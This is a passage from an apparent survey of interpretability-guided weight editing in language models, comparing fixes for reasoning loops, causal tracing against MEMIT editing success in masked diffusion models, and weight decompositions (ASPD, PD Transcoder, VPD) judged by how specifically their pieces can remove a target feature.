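The choice of weights made almost all the difference when the edit changed 1,398 of them, but hardly any when it changed 139,750, slightly more than Astra changed. An edit can therefore be a tiny share of the model and still be large enough to work almost anywhere once trained, so a random control has to match the size of the edit it tests. Improving the model was also easy in this case, since the unedited model already got 41.0% with reasoning turned off and an edit only had to stop the loops.

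These figures don't settle whether Astra chose its neurons well, because Astra applied a fixed projection while Syed trained randomly chosen weights. A matching control would apply the same projection to 64 random neurons in each of the two layers.

Choosing weights by gradient was effective, but it doesn't show what causes the loops. In the edit of 1,398 weights, 64% were in four columns in the first three layers, and the inputs to these columns hardly vary. One input averages −2.688 with a standard deviation of 0.067. If a column's input is always close to $\mu$, changing the column by a vector $\Delta$ adds about $\mu\Delta$ to the stream at every position. The change therefore acts like a bias vector, which this model doesn't have.

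Syed checked this by training only the four columns and then replacing the edit with three fixed vectors, one for each layer. On 96 problems, the unedited model scored 11.5%, the model with the trained columns 42.7%, and the unedited model with the three vectors added 45.8%. Following the gradient had led to a convenient place to add a constant push towards finishing, but such a place needn't help produce the loops.

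The two repairs also show that a fault can be repaired effectively in more than one place. They change different layers and write in nearly perpendicular directions. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit reached 52.1% in Syed's tests and the edit of 1,398 weights reached 45.7%. Adding the edit of 139,750 weights at half strength to Astra's gave 62.2%, so those two edits can't have quite the same effect.

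Not every weakness can be repaired this way. According to a Russian news report, *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026), Astra didn't significantly improve the mathematics of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops. The model's errors in arithmetic and algebra didn't come from a single local fault.

### Layer scores and editing success

If edits can succeed in many places, a score that correctly locates a behaviour may still be a poor guide to where to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) studied this for facts. According to Wang and Veitch, it found that causal tracing did not indicate which MLP layer was best to edit when overriding a stored fact.

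In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), Park and Jo revisited the question with masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides instead of always predicting the next token. They mainly used two models: LLaDA, which was trained from scratch, and Dream, which started from the weights of an ordinary Qwen model.

Park and Jo edited facts with MEMIT, an existing method with two steps. MEMIT first uses gradient descent to search for a change to an MLP's output, at the last token of the subject's name, that makes the model give the new answer. It then uses a formula to spread a weight change over several consecutive layers so that the MLPs produce this output without the added change. Park and Jo moved a window of four layers through each model and measured how often the edited model gave the new answer. They compared these success rates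 with the causal-tracing scores for the same windows.

The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. In Dream, a test that set MLP outputs to zero agreed with tracing as closely as gradient attribution did, so faulty tracing doesn't explain the low correlation. Dream's tracing scores fell after the early and middle layers, but edits to later layers still worked well. Tracing correctly identified the region containing the best window, layers 4–7, but wrongly suggested that later layers would be bad places to edit. So many layers may have worked because MEMIT's first step fits the edit to whichever layers the editor chooses. Many heads similarly worked in Wang and Veitch's experiment.

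Both correlations need some caution. Neighbouring windows share three of their four layers, so two smooth curves that rise and fall together will have a correlation near 1 even if they agree on little else. Ranks also don't show how small the differences are. In LLaDA-1.5, a later version of LLaDA, the success rate was between 89% and 95% in all five windows that Park and Jo tried.

The token position made a much larger difference. In the same model, edits succeeded 95% of the time at the last token of the subject's name, 68% at the first, and 41% at the token just after the name. The position with the highest tracing score wasn't always the best one to edit, though. In DiffuGPT-m, a much smaller model, tracing scores peaked at the first token of the name, but editing worked better at the last (91% against 62%).

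An edit can also fail in a good location because it was fitted badly, so a low success rate doesn't by itself show that the location is wrong. MEMIT's success rate on LLaDA fell from 92% for one-token answers to 27% for four-token answers. MEMIT had fitted the edit to inputs with the whole answer hidden, but LLaDA fills in a long answer in stages. When Park and Jo also fitted the edit to partly filled answers, in the same layers, the four-token rate rose to 73%. This version also used more optimization steps, but the extra steps alone raised the rate only to 39%.

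### The units available for selection

A score can choose only among the parts it is given. Most of the edits so far changed whole heads, neurons or rows, but a single head may do several unrelated things. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, divide a weight matrix into learned pieces instead:

$$Wx \approx \sum_c g_c\,u_c\,(v_c^\top x)$$

Each piece reads from the input $x$ along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. The gate $g_c$ determines whether the piece contributes at a given token, and training keeps most gates closed.

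They compared three ways of learning the pieces. ASPD, their own method, trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output and ties each gate to a feature of the model's activations. PD Transcoder, which they adapted from earlier work, also trains the pieces to reproduce the output but uses the same vector to open a gate and to read the input. VPD, an existing method, requires the pieces to add up to $W$ and trains the gates so that removing the pieces with closed gates hardly changes the model's final prediction.

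To test whether the pieces are useful for editing, Cao and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the output of the matrix. They picked one of its features as a target and scored every piece by attribution patching:

$$\text{score} = (e^\top u_c) \times \text{average of } g_c\,(v_c^\top x)$$

Here $e$ is the vector that the autoencoder uses to detect the feature, and the average covers the tokens where the feature is active. The score has the same two factors as the formula for orthogonalization.

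They subtracted between 1 and 50 of the highest-scoring pieces from the matrix, $W' = W - \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$, and ran the edited model on a million tokens. They then calculated the target feature's share of the total change in all features. If the target changes by 2 and all other features together by 38, the share is 2/40, or 0.05. They divided this share by the share for an equal number of random pieces, so a ratio of 1 means the chosen pieces did no better than random ones. A second test used sets of up to 50 target features. The table shows the ratio for one target, then for sets.

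| Decomposition | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 3.1 / 2.8 | 2.7 / 1.8 | 6.7 / 11.1 |
| PD Transcoder | 3.0 / 2.4 | 4.3 / 4.0 | 2.5 / 2.0 |
| VPD | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.5 / 0.4 | 0.9 / 0.8 |

The same kind of score beat random selection with the first two decompositions, but matched it or did worse with the third, VPD. A score can therefore fail to beat random selection because of the pieces it chooses from, rather than because of the score itself. Overlap between VPD's pieces could explain the failure in Gemma, but probably not in GPT-2 small. When pieces overlap, several are active on the same tokens, so removing any one disturbs many features. VPD's overlap was 0.44 in Gemma, compared with 0.03 for ASPD, but only 0.01 in GPT-2 small, where selection also failed.

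The size of the ratio is weak evidence of which of the two successful methods is better. In Qwen, the average share of the change that fell on a single target was nearly the same with ASPD (0.053) and PD Transcoder (0.050). The ratios differ mostly because removing random pieces was much less specific with ASPD (a share of roughly 0.008) than with PD Transcoder (0.02). Even in ASPD's best result, about 95% of the total change fell on features other than the target.

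The score also counts a piece only where its gate is open, while the subtraction removes the piece at every token. This mismatch could cause side effects that the score doesn't account for, much as Dhawan's scores failed when they were based on the wrong replacement.

Cao and colleagues edited one matrix in each model and measured the effects at that matrix's output, so the score had to predict only a single step of the computation. This may also favour ASPD and PD Transcoder, which learn to reproduce that output, over VPD, which learns to preserve the final prediction. Adding the output-reproduction objective to VPD didn't make selection reliably better than random, so the training objective can't fully explain the difference between the methods. But some of the features that VPD's pieces disturb may not affect the model's answers, so a test on those answers could rank the three methods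 differently.
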